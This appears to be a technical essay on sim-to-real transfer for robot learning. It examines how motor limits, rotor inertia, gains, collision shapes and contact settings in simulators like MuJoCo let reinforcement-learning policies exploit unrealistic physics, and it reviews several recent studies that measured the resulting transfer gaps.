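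The torque a motor can deliver depends on how long it has to sustain it, as well as on its speed. Google DeepMind notes that a motor's peak current is typically 5 to 10 times the current it can sustain indefinitely without overheating. If the simulated force range matches the peak, a policy can use that torque for a whole episode, but if it matches the sustained value, the policy can't make short bursts that the real robot could manage. Heat also raises the resistance of the copper windings by about 0.4% per degree, so a motor 60 degrees hotter loses about a fifth of its stall torque.

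MuJoCo has had a built-in actuator with this envelope since version 3.7.0, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026. The actuator can model winding temperature but, unlike many real controllers, it doesn't lower the current limit as the motor heats up. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-training software, also offers the basic envelope. An existing model with a fixed force range keeps that range until someone finds the motor's constants and replaces the model's actuators.

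### Training with realistic motor limits

Three robot studies published in 2026 built motor measurements or motor physics into training. They differ in how much of the torque-speed envelope they used and in what they compared it with.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, measured the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors. For the simulator, they reduced each curve to two fixed limits, the torque and speed at its corner. These limits are 60 N m and 12.57 radians per second for the knee, and 45 N m and 16.76 radians per second for the hip joint that swings the leg forward, so either joint can deliver at most about 750 watts. If the simulator enforces both limits, the policy never gets torque that the real motor can't deliver, but it also can't use the sloping part of the curve, where the real motor turns faster with less torque.

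The T1 walked at up to 1 metre per second and ran at up to 2. Chen and colleagues plotted hip angle against knee angle over a stride, and the loops from simulation and from the robot had similar shapes at 0.6 and 2.0 metres per second. This is evidence of sim-to-real transfer, but it doesn't show what the motor limits contributed, because the team didn't train a comparison policy without them. The policy also benefited from corrected armature, domain randomization and a reward for resembling recorded motions.

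Wang and colleagues asked much more of the motors. Their G1 performs flips, handsprings and breakdancing by following recorded motions. They first trained one large policy to imitate many specialist policies, then froze it and trained a small second policy to correct its commands. The torque-speed envelope entered only at this second stage. On the real robot, they tested the frozen policy alone and then added the new training conditions one at a time:

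| Training | Flips | Breakdance | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | Unstable | Unstable | Failed |
| With corrections trained under motor limits | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| With wider domain randomization as well | Stable | Stable | Failed, mainly from power protection |
| With a penalty on hard braking as well | Stable | Stable | Stable |

The improvement in flips is consistent with the frozen policy having commanded more torque than the motors could deliver. But the motor limits and the correcting policy were introduced together, and no correcting policy was trained under a fixed torque limit for comparison. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the torque-speed envelope.

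It also doesn't measure exploitation. The policy is rewarded for matching a recorded motion, so it can't keep raising its score by moving faster, as a policy can in the Ant task. Still, the trouble on hardware was barely visible in simulation. On the team's hardest set of motions, the frozen policy succeeded in 95.2% of simulated trials and the fully trained system in 95.6%. The difference was much clearer on the robot, where the full system completed 91% of 157 attempts.

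The penalty on hard braking discourages motors from sending too much power back towards the battery when a leg absorbs a landing. The envelope does not account for this power, and too much of it can trigger the robot's protective shutdown. The penalty starts when a knee absorbs more than 150 watts, and at 650 watts it subtracts 10 points, twice the maximum total tracking reward for a step. The power cut-offs in some Go1 training also restrict the motors. Even with the penalty, a few landings on the real G1 caused excess current or a drop in battery voltage, although the same motions ran reliably in simulation.

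*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the envelope. Its robot, the 36.5-kilogram quadruped BlackPanther2, is a good test because it runs fast enough to reach the sloping part of the curve. The paper's motor model also includes two effects that the straight line derived above omits. First, part of a brushless motor's supply voltage goes to a component that produces no torque. This component grows with both speed and torque, so the simple formula overestimates the torque available in a sprint. Second, magnetic saturation makes each extra ampere produce less torque at high currents.

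The team trained policies in the simulator Isaac Gym with three versions of the motor limits, keeping the rewards, the range of speed commands and the amount of training the same. They then tested all three in MuJoCo with realistic limits:

| Motor limits during training | Top speed in the test (m/s) | Rocking of the body (full model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full torque at every permitted speed | 11.0 | 1.21 |
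| Simple DC motor | 11.7 | 1.07 |
| Full motor model | 12.4 | 1.00 |

With everything else equal, a realistic motor model raised the top speed by 13% and reduced the rocking. Half of the speed gain came from the simple DC model, so the basic envelope is worth having even without the refinements. The full model both refines the envelope's shape and adds the saturation correction, so its additional gain may not be due to the envelope alone.

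According to Tao and colleagues, the policy trained without the envelope exploits torque that the hardware can't supply, so the robot lacks power and begins to pitch back and forth when realistic limits cut that torque off. This explanation is plausible, but the top speeds don't prove it. The result could also be an ordinary transfer failure, in which the policy does worse in the test because it was never trained with weaker motors at high speed, even if the surplus torque never made it faster in training.

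The comparison also took place entirely in simulation. The team reports hardware results only for the full method, which reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors. The outdoor speed is 6% below the 12.4 reached in simulation. The paper lists simulated and outdoor top speeds for three earlier quadruped systems. Hound, whose training also included motor limits that depend on speed, was 9% slower outdoors than in simulation, while the other two were 32% and 39% slower. These robots differ in their bodies, training and test conditions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

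Measuring the top speed of the policy trained without the envelope, under the unrealistic motor limits it was trained with, would help to distinguish exploitation from poor transfer. If it ran at 14 metres per second and no policy trained with the envelope could match it, the surplus torque would account for the difference. If it reached only 12.4 metres per second, omitting the envelope would have made the policy worse on realistic motors without increasing its return in training.

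## Position gains, rotor inertia and joint friction

A simulated joint that stays within its torque limit can still respond faster than the real one. Its response also depends on its controller's gains, the motor's rotor inertia, and friction in the motor and gearbox. These values are often wrong in model files, partly because MuJoCo sets rotor inertia and joint friction to zero by default.

### Torque commands and position targets

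In the Gym tasks, the policy commands torque directly. If it keeps commanding torque in one direction, the leg accelerates until damping, a joint stop or the ground holds it back.

Most Menagerie robots have position actuators, which turn a target angle u into a torque of kₚ(u − q) − kᵥω, where q is the joint's angle and ω is its angular velocity. The position gains are the stiffness kₚ, which pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the damping kᵥ, which slows the joint as it moves.

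In MotrixSim's copy of the Go2 file, the joint has a stiffness of 50 N m per radian and a damping gain of 0.5. These gains are so soft that the joint must be 0.48 radians (27 degrees) from its target before the torque reaches the limit of the force range. To hold a load of 10 N m, the joint must be 0.2 radians short of its target, so a policy learns to set targets that the joint will not reach. If the real robot's controller were twice as stiff, the same targets would produce twice the torque.

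Playground's policies set new targets 50 times a second. In its joystick tasks, each output is an offset from a fixed default posture. In its other tasks, such as getting up after a fall, Playground adds each output to the previous target. Outputs in the same direction then accumulate, while alternating outputs only move the target back and forth by one step. Adding outputs this way makes rapid reversals less useful, whatever the robot model.

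### How a gearbox multiplies rotor inertia

If a gearbox has a ratio of N, the motor's rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. With a rotor inertia of Iᵣ, its kinetic energy is

½Iᵣ(Nω)² = ½(N²Iᵣ)ω²,

so the joint moves as if it had an additional inertia of

I_a = N²Iᵣ.

This is the armature. Because the gear ratio enters as a square, a tiny rotor can dominate the motion of a light limb.

The LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints, is a good example. Zakka and colleagues took one of its servo motors apart and found a rotor with a mass of 2 grams and a radius of 4.12 millimetres. Treating it as a uniform cylinder gives

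Iᵣ = ½mr² = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ kg m².

The supplier's data sheet gives a gear ratio of 288.35, so the armature is

288.35² × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0014 kg m².

The 2-gram rotor resists acceleration as much as a 140-gram weight fixed to the finger 10 centimetres from the joint. Measuring the rotor's radius 10% too large would raise this estimate by 21%.

Friction was harder to measure, so the team set it to 10% of the motor's maximum torque and varied it widely during training. The team used the data sheet to convert the gains, because the servo's controller works in different units and commands a current rather than a torque. They also randomized the gains, because the servo does not measure its motor current and may not follow the formula exactly. Of the hand's motor parameters, only the armature is therefore based on hardware measurements, and its value assumes a uniform rotor.

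### Too much inertia in toy bodies, too little by default

| Model | Armature (kg m²) | Joint damping (N m per rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in MuJoCo Blueprints | 1 | 1 |
| Cheetah on Hugging Face, joint defaults | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Go2, MJX version | 0.01 | 2 |
| MuJoCo default | 0 | 0 |

The Ant's armature is far too large for its body. The lower leg has an inertia of about 0.008 kg m² around its joint, based on the shapes and density of its parts, and the armature is more than 120 times that. Producing that armature with the LEAP hand's rotor would require a gear ratio of about 7,700. The armature does steady the legs, which was its purpose in MuJoCo Blueprints. At the full 150 N m, the lower leg would accelerate at about 18,500 radians per second squared without the armature, but the armature reduces this to about 150.

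This compensates for one unrealistic value with another, and as a side effect the joints can store a lot of energy. An armature of 1 stores 50 joules when the joint turns at 10 radians per second, enough to lift the whole Ant more than 5 metres. When the leg hits the ground, some of that energy can throw the body. A Go2 joint's armature stores half a joule at the same speed.

The cheetah file on Hugging Face comes from a version of the body made for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks similar to Gym's. It scales the body to 14 kilograms, close to the Go2's 15.2, but its default armature is ten times the Go2's. By default, every joint also has a passive spring that pulls it back to a rest angle, which ordinary geared motors don't have. Individual joints can override these defaults, so the default damping of 0.01 doesn't reliably indicate how a driven joint behaves.

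The Go2's armature is 0.01 for all twelve joints, which suggests a rounded estimate. It still matters because, according to the masses in the file, the shin and foot have an inertia of only about 0.0063 kg m² around the knee. Without the armature, the total inertia at the knee would fall by about 60%, and the motor could accelerate the shin 2.6 times as fast.

### Why light joints reward chattering

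A policy chatters when its commands reverse direction at nearly every step. On a real robot, chattering produces heat, noise and wear but little movement, because the motor uses its torque to reverse its own rotor. A simulated joint with no rotor inertia (`armature` in MuJoCo) and little friction can move a useful distance between reversals.

The size of the effect follows from the position-control law. Suppose that the target swings back and forth f times a second, with Ω = 2πf. Below the torque limit, the joint swings by a fraction

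kₚ / √((kₚ − IΩ²)² + (cΩ)²)

of the target's swing, where I is the total inertia and c the joint damping plus the damping gain. The fastest flutter that a 50 Hz policy can command is 25 Hz, one target up and the next one down. For the Go2's knee, with the thigh held still and the foot in the air, the fractions are:

| Armature | Joint damping | Fraction of a 25 Hz flutter that reaches the shin |
|---|---|---|
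| 0.01 | 2 | 9% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 38% |

With both values at zero, the shin swings four times as far in response to the flutter. A target that swings by 0.2 radians each way would then move the foot 16 millimetres each way instead of 4. In the real robot, reversing a rotor with an armature of 0.01 through the same motion would take nearly 19 of the available 24 N m. Without the armature, the simulated motor doesn't need this torque.

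Chattering pushes the body forward a little each cycle if the foot presses harder on the floor while moving backwards than while moving forwards. It carries much less risk of a fall than a long stride, and a reward for forward speed treats this movement like any other. The Ant's penalty on motor commands does not prevent chattering, because it depends on the size of a command and not on how much the command changes. Alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 therefore incurs the same penalty as a constant command of 0.1.

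Dry friction resists motion with a constant torque, which suppresses small flutter. With 1 N m of dry friction and a stiffness of 50 N m/rad, a joint at rest with no load does not move until the target is more than 0.02 radians away. Without dry friction, a modeled joint responds to target changes of any size.

The Ant's oversized armature works against chattering. Even at full torque, chattering at 25 Hz would swing a joint by only about a third of a degree each way, so a policy has more to gain from long, powerful strokes. Chattering is a greater risk for a realistic robot whose file leaves the armature at zero. These are predictions from mechanics, and none of the experiments below tested them directly by training policies with and without armature and comparing their returns and how often their commands reverse.

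Low inertia can also make the simulation jitter. The MJX version of the Go2 turns off a MuJoCo option that keeps joint damping stable, and it uses time steps of 4 milliseconds. At each step, damping changes the joint's speed by a fraction cΔt/I, where Δt is the length of the step. For the knee, this fraction is about 0.6 with the armature and 1.6 without it. If it is above 1, damping overshoots and reverses the joint's direction at every step. Without armature, the oscillation would grow with a step of just under 5 milliseconds, and damping would add energy to the joint instead of removing it. The engine's method would be partly responsible for the error, but a correct armature would prevent it.

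Something similar may explain a failure that D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *SKooP*. They trained a quadruped, the Cyberdog 2, to walk on its hind legs in the simulator Isaac Gym, where armature is zero by default. They report that zero armature causes failure in MuJoCo but do not analyse why. With an armature of 0.002 or 0.005, the policy ran in MuJoCo without failing, although its errors in turning speed were two to three times as large as in Isaac Gym. The policy had learned without rotor inertia and still worked with it, so its success on this task did not depend on the inertia being absent.

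### Fitting inertia and friction to a real robot

Researchers recognized early that simulating motors as ideal was a major cause of failed transfer to real robots. In 2018, Tan and colleagues gave the simulated Minitaur a better motor model and realistic delays. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a neural network on recordings from the joints of the quadruped ANYmal and used it to predict torque in simulation. More recent methods often return to a few physical constants, which are easier to check and can go directly into a model file.

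Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, fitted such constants using only the commanded and measured motion of a joint. Their simulator calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated motion, and the fitting procedure uses this to adjust the parameter in the right direction. They first tested the method on a single motor with a 210:1 gearbox. A neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand predicted the joint's position with an average error of 14.2 thousandths of a radian. Fitting just the stiffness, damping and armature to recorded motion reduced the error to 8.7, which was about four-fifths of the improvement from a fitted network with about 1,200 parameters, whose error was 7.5.

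The team then compared two walking policies on a small legged robot, the miniPi. Both policies had the same reward and training settings, with no domain randomization. One learned with the simulator's default armature, dry friction and damping, and the other with fitted values of 0.0066 kg m² for armature, 0.18 for dry friction and 0.28 for damping. Each policy controlled the real robot in ten walks of seven seconds each.

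| Model used in training | Distance travelled (m) | Unwanted rotation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Default values | 1.12 ± 0.13 | 109 ± 14 |
| Fitted values | 1.64 ± 0.08 | 27 ± 6 |

This is strong evidence that the default values were harmful. With only these three properties changed, the robot went 46% further and turned off course by a quarter as much. The team changed all three at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered most. They also gave no returns from training, so the result is evidence of a mismatch between the simulation and the real robot, but not that the first policy gained anything by exploiting its weightless rotors. That policy may have walked no better in the default simulation than the second did in the fitted one, and transferred badly only because the real joints responded more slowly.

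Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, applied a similar idea to whole robots with a method called PACE. The robot hangs in the air while its joints follow a wave of rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. PACE then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the values that best reproduce the recorded joint angles. Each joint has four parameters: armature, damping, dry friction and an offset in its measured angle. A robot with twelve joints has 49 parameters, including a single delay for the whole robot.

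The position gains are not among them, for a mathematical reason. Ignoring delay and dry friction, a joint that carries no load obeys

I_a q̈ + d q̇ = kₚ(u − q) − kᵥ q̇,

where q̇ and q̈ are its speed and acceleration and d is its damping. Doubling I_a, d, kₚ and kᵥ doubles every term and leaves the motion unchanged, so motion alone reveals only the ratios between them. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore use the known gains of the robot's controller. In the single-motor test, Kovalev and colleagues could fit stiffness and armature together because the motor moved a known load, which fixes the scale.

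ANYmal's structure restricted the in-air recordings to 2 Hz, so a good fit to them is weak evidence about a joint that reverses 25 times a second. An error in armature affects a leg most while it is swinging. Once the foot is on the ground, the leg has to move the body, and the team estimates that ANYmal's body has 10 to 100 times the inertia of the leg and motor.

Policies trained with the fitted parameters transferred to three main robots and ten others without any randomization of their dynamics, although the team still varied floor friction and pushed the simulated robots. ANYmal used 32% less energy for a given weight and distance than with earlier methods. Bjelonic and colleagues say the fitted model let them use a reward with only four terms: following speed commands, saving energy, avoiding collisions and landing softly. If other rewards need many more terms partly to suppress motions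 that earn more reward under a poor model, this indirectly supports the idea that fidelity reduces exploits. But the energy term also penalizes chattering, so the short reward doesn't show that the model alone was enough.

### Stiffer gains on real hardware

High stiffness amplifies every fluctuation in a policy's output. When the target jumps by a small angle, the torque jumps by that angle times kₚ. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, compared two sets of gains on the Unitree G1 humanoid. They derived the softer set from each joint's armature:

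kₚ = I_aω₀² and kᵥ = 2ζI_aω₀,

with ω₀ set to 10 cycles per second, or about 63 radians per second, and the damping ratio ζ to 2. A joint with a heavier rotor therefore gets a stiffer controller, and every joint responds at a similar rate. Working backwards from the knee's stiffness of 99 gives an armature of about 0.025 kg m². The other set follows values common in recent humanoid projects and is generally stiffer, with 150 at the knee and at the waist.

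The researchers trained one policy with each set and tested both on 1,024 recorded human motions in simulation. Neither policy fell, and neither was clearly more accurate. The stiffer set raised peak torque by 13% over the whole body and by 41% in the upper body, while average torque hardly changed. They also compared the two policies on the real robot, using one crouching motion. Average torque was again the same, at about 4.5 N m, but with the stiffer set peak torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 N m and the ankles oscillated more after the crouch.

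The two policies also differed in how far one unit of output moves a target, so stiffness alone may not explain the higher peaks. At the knee, one unit adds 75 N m of torque with the stiffer set and 35 N m with the softer one. The hardware result comes from a single motion and suggests that stiff gains make the robot work harder for no clear benefit, but neither policy gained a clear advantage in simulation that it then lost on the robot.

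An experiment with a Franka Panda arm did find such a loss. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies in MuJoCo to pick up a block, using four kinds of command. All four succeeded in 98% to 100% of simulated attempts. On the real arm, each had 12 attempts:

| What the policy commands | Real success | Jerk (m/s³) |
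|---|---|---|
| Change in joint angle | 100% | 52.6 |
| Joint speed | 100% | 16.0 |
| Change in hand position and orientation | 42% | 26.9 |
| Speed of the hand | 0% | 24.6 |

Commanding joint speeds and commanding changes in joint angle both succeeded every time, but commanding changes in angle produced more than three times the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. According to Azimi and colleagues, this is because a fluctuation in a target angle is multiplied by the stiffness and goes straight into the torque, whereas a fluctuation in a target speed partly averages out before it affects the joint's position. Policies that commanded joint angles worked reliably on the real arm only after the team tuned the arm's controller and lowered the stiffness to stop vibrations.

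Commanding changes in the hand's position was the fastest method in simulation but succeeded in fewer than half of the attempts on the real robot. This looks like simulator exploitation. Hand commands have to be converted to joint angles, which can jump abruptly in some postures, and ideal simulated motors may follow jumps that real motors can't. But the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from other possible causes. Errors in the arm's dimensions would also make the hand miss its target, and the team scaled the commands differently in simulation and on the robot.

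### A policy that learned with perfect joints

The strongest hint of exploitation comes from a simulation without motor dynamics. Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to move the G1's left hand to a target. At each training step, every joint moved at exactly the commanded speed, and the simulator then calculated the torque this motion would have required. Over 1,000 test targets, the calculated torque reached 199 N m at the shoulder, although the G1's MuJoCo model limits that joint to 25 N m.

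The reward did little to discourage such violent motion. It subtracted 0.00005 times the squared torque, so a step at 199 N m reduced the reward by about 2 points, while reaching the target added 700. Because of the discount factor, reaching the target a tenth of a second sooner increased the discounted value of that bonus by about 10%.

The team then ran the finished policy in MuJoCo with torque limits and a position controller, at four stiffness levels. The policy had succeeded 72% of the time on the same 100 targets with perfect joints.

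| Stiffness | Success in MuJoCo | Steps at saturation | Energy per attempt (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42% | 12% | 231 |
| 50 | 44% | 35% | 351 |
| 100 | 55% | 62% | 660 |
| 400 | 56% | 96% | 1,025 |

Stiffer gains brought the joints closer to the perfect tracking of the training simulation but used more than four times the energy. It is doubtful that they improved the success rate, since a repeat with 200 targets at the highest stiffness gave only 46%. Deniz and colleagues conclude that the gap of 20 to 25 points is largely independent of the gains, although the gaps in their sweep range from 16 to 30 points.

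The old policy lost a good part of its success when rerun with corrected physics, as one would expect of a simulator exploit. Nobody trained a new policy with realistic joints, so it is unclear whether the old score was unachievable with such joints or the policy was just tuned to the wrong physics. Some evidence supports the second explanation. A simple planned trajectory reached every target in the original simulation using an average of 22 joules, against 98 for the policy's successful attempts, so the task did not require extreme torque. However, the planner was given the final joint angles in advance, while the policy had to work them out.

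Tests on the real robot suggested something similar. The team used a stiffness of 50 and chose only targets within the arm's reach and not too close to the body. All 30 attempts ended within the tolerance set for training, and no joint exerted more than 20.9 N m. For these targets, the policy did not need the higher torques that its training simulation had allowed.

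## Collision shapes and contact settings

A simulated robot with realistic motors can still make contact unrealistically. Its feet may grip too well or sink into the floor, and parts that would block each other on the real robot may pass through one another. These errors come from the shapes the engine uses to detect contacts and a few numbers that set how each contact behaves.

### Drawn shapes and colliding shapes

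A Menagerie model represents most parts of a robot with both visual geoms and collision geoms. The visual geoms use the manufacturer's detailed meshes, which are surfaces made of many small triangles. Only the collision geoms, which the viewer hides by default, can make contact. Zakka explains that these are boxes, spheres and capsules wherever a part's shape allows, because simple shapes take little compute to check for collisions and produce a small, well-defined set of contact points.

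In the Franka Panda model, one collision geom on a fingertip pad is a box measuring 17 by 8 by 17 millimetres. Link 5 is more intricate and has three collision meshes, because MuJoCo computes contacts almost entirely between convex shapes and a single convex shape would fit the link badly.

A shape is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ball and a brick are convex, while a cup and a horseshoe are not. To find where two shapes touch, the engine's general method searches step by step for their closest points. If both shapes are convex, a search that keeps shortening the distance finds those points, but with a cup it could stop at the rim and miss a closer point inside.

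MuJoCo accepts non-convex meshes, but it computes collisions using each mesh's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. It gives no warning, and the viewer still draws the original mesh, so the robot looks correct unless the user turns on the display of convex hulls.

### What a convex hull fills in

A hull contains the whole original part, so it can only add material. *Optimizing Robot Model Meshes*, a guide from the robotics company PickNik, gives the example of an open-topped box, which becomes a solid cube. ros2_control's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries* warns that the hull of an object modelled in one piece blocks a robot from features it needs to reach.

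The error can be large compared with the contacts that matter. For example, if an L-shaped part has two arms, each 20 centimetres long on the outside and 10 centimetres thick, its convex hull closes off the inner corner with a flat, invisible surface 7 centimetres from the corner.

Extra material usually makes a task harder, since a gripper can't reach into a cup that the engine treats as solid. It could also make a task easier by letting an object rest on the invisible wall across the L. A policy that learned to carry the object there would drop it on the real robot. A better robot model would remove this simulator exploit.

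The usual remedy is to divide the part into convex pieces. Each piece gets a hull, but those hulls fill in much less empty space. Menagerie uses two programs for this, V-HACD and the newer CoACD. *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoACD.

More pieces do not necessarily make a simulation slower. *Convex Primitive Decomposition for Collision Detection* (Knodt and Gao, 2026) compares a new method with CoACD and V-HACD on a complicated mesh of 264,328 triangles. The new method produced 1,480 simple shapes, nearly all boxes, while CoACD produced 107 hulls and V-HACD 75. The simple shapes ran faster in a test that dropped spheres onto the object. The largest error was 3.8% of the object's diagonal with the new method, 3.9% with CoACD and 5.1% with V-HACD, although V-HACD had the smallest average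 error. On a part with a 30-centimetre diagonal, 4% would be 12 millimetres. Most robot links are simpler than this mesh and should fit better, but even a careful decomposition leaves some error.

### Which parts of a body can touch

The Ant's sphere and capsules are already convex, and the engine uses the same shapes for drawing and for collisions, so the Ant has no hull error. Its collision shapes also can't differ from a real machine's, because the Ant doesn't model one.

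The Gym bodies can still differ from a real robot in which of their parts are able to collide. Google DeepMind describes the rules. Two shapes on the same part never collide, and by default neither do two parts joined directly by a joint, since they would otherwise be in permanent contact. For the remaining pairs, each shape has two whole numbers, `contype` and `conaffinity`, which the engine compares bit by bit. Two shapes can collide only if

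(contype₁ & conaffinity₂) or (contype₂ & conaffinity₁)

is not zero. Both numbers are 1 by default, so everything can collide. If a file sets `conaffinity` to 0 for every shape on the robot and leaves it at 1 for the floor, the robot still stands on the floor but its limbs pass through each other.

This setting can remove many contacts. Walker2d, as the Farama Foundation describes it, has seven parts and six hinges. Seven parts make 21 pairs, and the hinges rule out six, leaving 15 that could collide. Because the body moves only in a vertical plane, its legs can pass each other only if they are set side by side or if the file allows one to go through the other. Real legs need sideways clearance, and a gait learned without that constraint may not work on a real robot.

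### When a foot slips

Friction limits the sideways force on a foot to at most μ times the force pressing the foot down, where μ is the friction coefficient. MuJoCo gives each shape three coefficients, for sliding, twisting and rolling, with defaults of 1, 0.005 and 0.0001.

The contact dimension, `condim`, determines which kinds of friction the engine applies. At 1 the contact has no friction, and at the default of 3 it resists sliding only. A value of 4 adds resistance to twisting, and 6 also adds resistance to rolling. In MotrixSim's copy of the MJX file, the Go2's feet are spheres with a `condim` of 3. A sphere touches a flat floor at one point, so the simulated robot can pivot on a foot without resistance, whereas a real rubber foot presses on a small patch of floor and resists the twist.

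Google DeepMind explains that when two shapes touch, the engine uses the larger of their friction coefficients and the larger of their contact dimensions, unless one shape has a higher priority. The floor's settings can therefore override the robot's. In the same Go2 file, for example, the trunk has ordinary friction on a floor with the default contact dimension of 3, even though the file gives every shape except the feet a dimension of 1, the setting for frictionless contact.

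A friction error in Walker2d lasted until version 5, when the Farama Foundation raised the right foot's coefficient from 0.9 to match the left foot's 1.9. Before that, if the floor's own coefficient was no higher than 0.9, the left foot could accelerate the body at up to 18.6 metres per second squared while carrying its full weight, but the right foot at only 8.8. With MuJoCo's default floor friction, the right foot's limit would have been 9.8. A policy could therefore benefit from limping, pushing off harder with the left foot.

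The correction made the feet equal but not necessarily realistic. A block with a friction coefficient of 1.9 would stay put on a 62-degree slope, a better grip than most rubber soles have on a dry floor. The old right foot, which would have held on slopes up to 42 degrees, was closer to an ordinary shoe. The change removed a flaw in the benchmark but also lets both feet push harder than before.

### When a foot sinks

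Contacts in MuJoCo are slightly soft, so a resting object sinks a little into the floor. The `solimp` setting controls this through the contact's impedance d, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the contact overrides the motion that would happen without it. When d is near 1, the contact is almost rigid. The first number in `solimp` is the impedance at first touch, the second is its final value D, and the third is the depth at which it reaches D.

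Google DeepMind's formulas give the depth r at which a simple block comes to rest:

r = (1 − d) g T² (D/d)²,

where g is gravity and T is a time constant, 0.02 seconds by default. The impedance d depends on the depth, so the equation has to be solved by trial.

Softness also affects slipping. A soft contact resists sideways motion like thick oil, so a loaded foot creeps slowly even when the pull is well below the friction limit. If a slope pulls the block sideways with acceleration a, its steady creeping speed is

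v = (1 − d)/d × aDT/2.

The setting `impratio` divides this speed. Values above the default of 1 make the contact stiffer against sliding than against sinking, without raising the friction coefficient.

In a discussion on the Menagerie repository, a user called Nate711 pointed out that the MJX file for Google's Barkour did not set `impratio`, although the library's other quadrupeds set it to 100. The user also questioned the third `solimp` number, 31 millimetres, which they thought was probably larger than the foot. A maintainer replied that the foot was 35 millimetres across, and that the Unitree A1, with a 40-millimetre foot, used the same `solimp`. The file left out `impratio` because support for it would arrive only with the next MuJoCo release.

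The two formulas show why the missing setting mattered. The table applies them to a block on level ground and on a 12-degree slope, with `impratio` at 1 and the foot's settings taking priority over the floor's.

| `solimp` values | Depth at rest (mm) | Creep on the slope (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo default: 0.9, 0.95, 1 mm | 0.4 | 2 |
| Go2 in MotrixSim's copy: 0.9, 0.95, 23 mm | 0.4 | 2 |
| Barkour and A1: 0.015, 1, 31 mm | 14 | 30 |

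With `impratio` at 100, the last block would creep at only 0.3 millimetres per second. The Go2's third number is also large, about the radius of its foot, but the block hardly sinks because the contact is already stiff at first touch. Barkour's contact is soft mainly because its first number is 0.015, a setting the discussion did not address. If the engine averaged Barkour's settings with those of a default floor, as it does when neither shape has priority, the block would sink about 5 millimetres instead of 14.

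A real robot will not match these figures exactly, because its weight rests on several feet and the depth also depends on the inertia of its legs. Some softness is realistic, since rubber feet compress. But if a simulated foot creeps at 3 centimetres per second, a policy can turn the robot or change its stance without lifting its feet, while a real foot might stick.

Setting `impratio` to 100 is not always enough by itself. The MuJoCo reference advises against high values with the engine's default friction model, which replaces the circular limit on sideways force with a simpler, four-sided one. When slipping is a problem, Google DeepMind recommends the more accurate elliptic model, a large `impratio` and a more exact solution of the contact forces. These settings can slow the simulation, which is often why a model for fast training is less faithful than the standard one.

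### Letting only the feet collide

Training runs need hundreds of millions of simulation steps, and contacts take up much of the computing time. In MJX, computing time depends on how many contacts are possible, even if few of them occur, so a shape that never touches anything still slows the simulation.

Zakka and colleagues therefore simplified the robots in Playground. In the joystick tasks, only the feet can collide. The tasks that need the rest of the body, such as getting up after a fall, use a full set of simple shapes. The speeds for the Go1 on one data-centre graphics card were:

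| Go1 task | What can collide | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick, flat ground | Feet | 417,000 |
| Joystick, rough ground | Feet | 291,000 |
| Handstand | Full body | 204,000 |
| Getting up | Full body | 96,000 |

At these rates, 200 million steps take 8 minutes for walking on flat ground and 35 minutes for getting up. The tasks differ in other ways, so collision shapes don't explain the whole difference. For Spot, getting up was only about a third slower than walking.

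The team also reduced contacts for toy bodies in Playground's versions of the DeepMind Control Suite tasks. It turned off all contacts for a swimming fish and limited the cheetah to six contact points.

The Go2 file in MotrixSim's copy is less extreme, but its collision geometry is still very sparse. Apart from the feet, its collision geoms have no specified type, so MuJoCo treats them as spheres and ignores the extra size numbers, which would fit boxes or cylinders. The trunk becomes one sphere with a radius of 57 millimetres in the middle and two smaller ones at the front, with nothing behind the middle sphere. Most of the shin is represented by two small spheres 66 millimetres apart, and another leg's 45-millimetre foot could pass between them. Someone may have left out the types deliberately, since spheres take the least computation to test for collisions, or by mistake.

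This is a thought experiment about what a policy could do with a body that collides only at its feet. Zakka and colleagues do not report seeing either behaviour.

First, the trunk could sink through the floor. A quadruped with the Go2's joint ranges can raise its feet almost 20 centimetres above its hips, so its trunk could hang below the floor while its feet stayed on top. Hanging is more stable than standing because the weight is below the points of support, so the robot would rarely fall over. Playground ends a joystick episode when the robot turns upside down, but this condition would not end the episode here because a hanging trunk is still upright.

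Second, the legs could pass through each other. A robot pushed hard to the right has to step further to the right to catch itself. If its shins don't collide, the left leg can swing through the right one and land where it is needed. On the real robot, the legs would hit each other and the robot would fall.

Playground's reward discourages hanging and crossed legs mainly by favouring postures close to the normal standing pose. Hanging would lose that reward at every step. Crossing the legs would lose it only briefly, and that loss could be worth taking to avoid a fall. The published reward terms include none for trunk height or collisions between legs. The Ant task's minimum torso height would prevent hanging but not crossed legs.

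The joystick policies worked on a real Go1 and three real humanoids without further training, so their walking can't have depended much on passing through the floor or through their own legs. It is harder to rule out that the legs pass through each other during a recovery, because this might happen only after an unusual push. Replaying the simulated motions with the full collision shapes would reveal any overlap without risking a robot.

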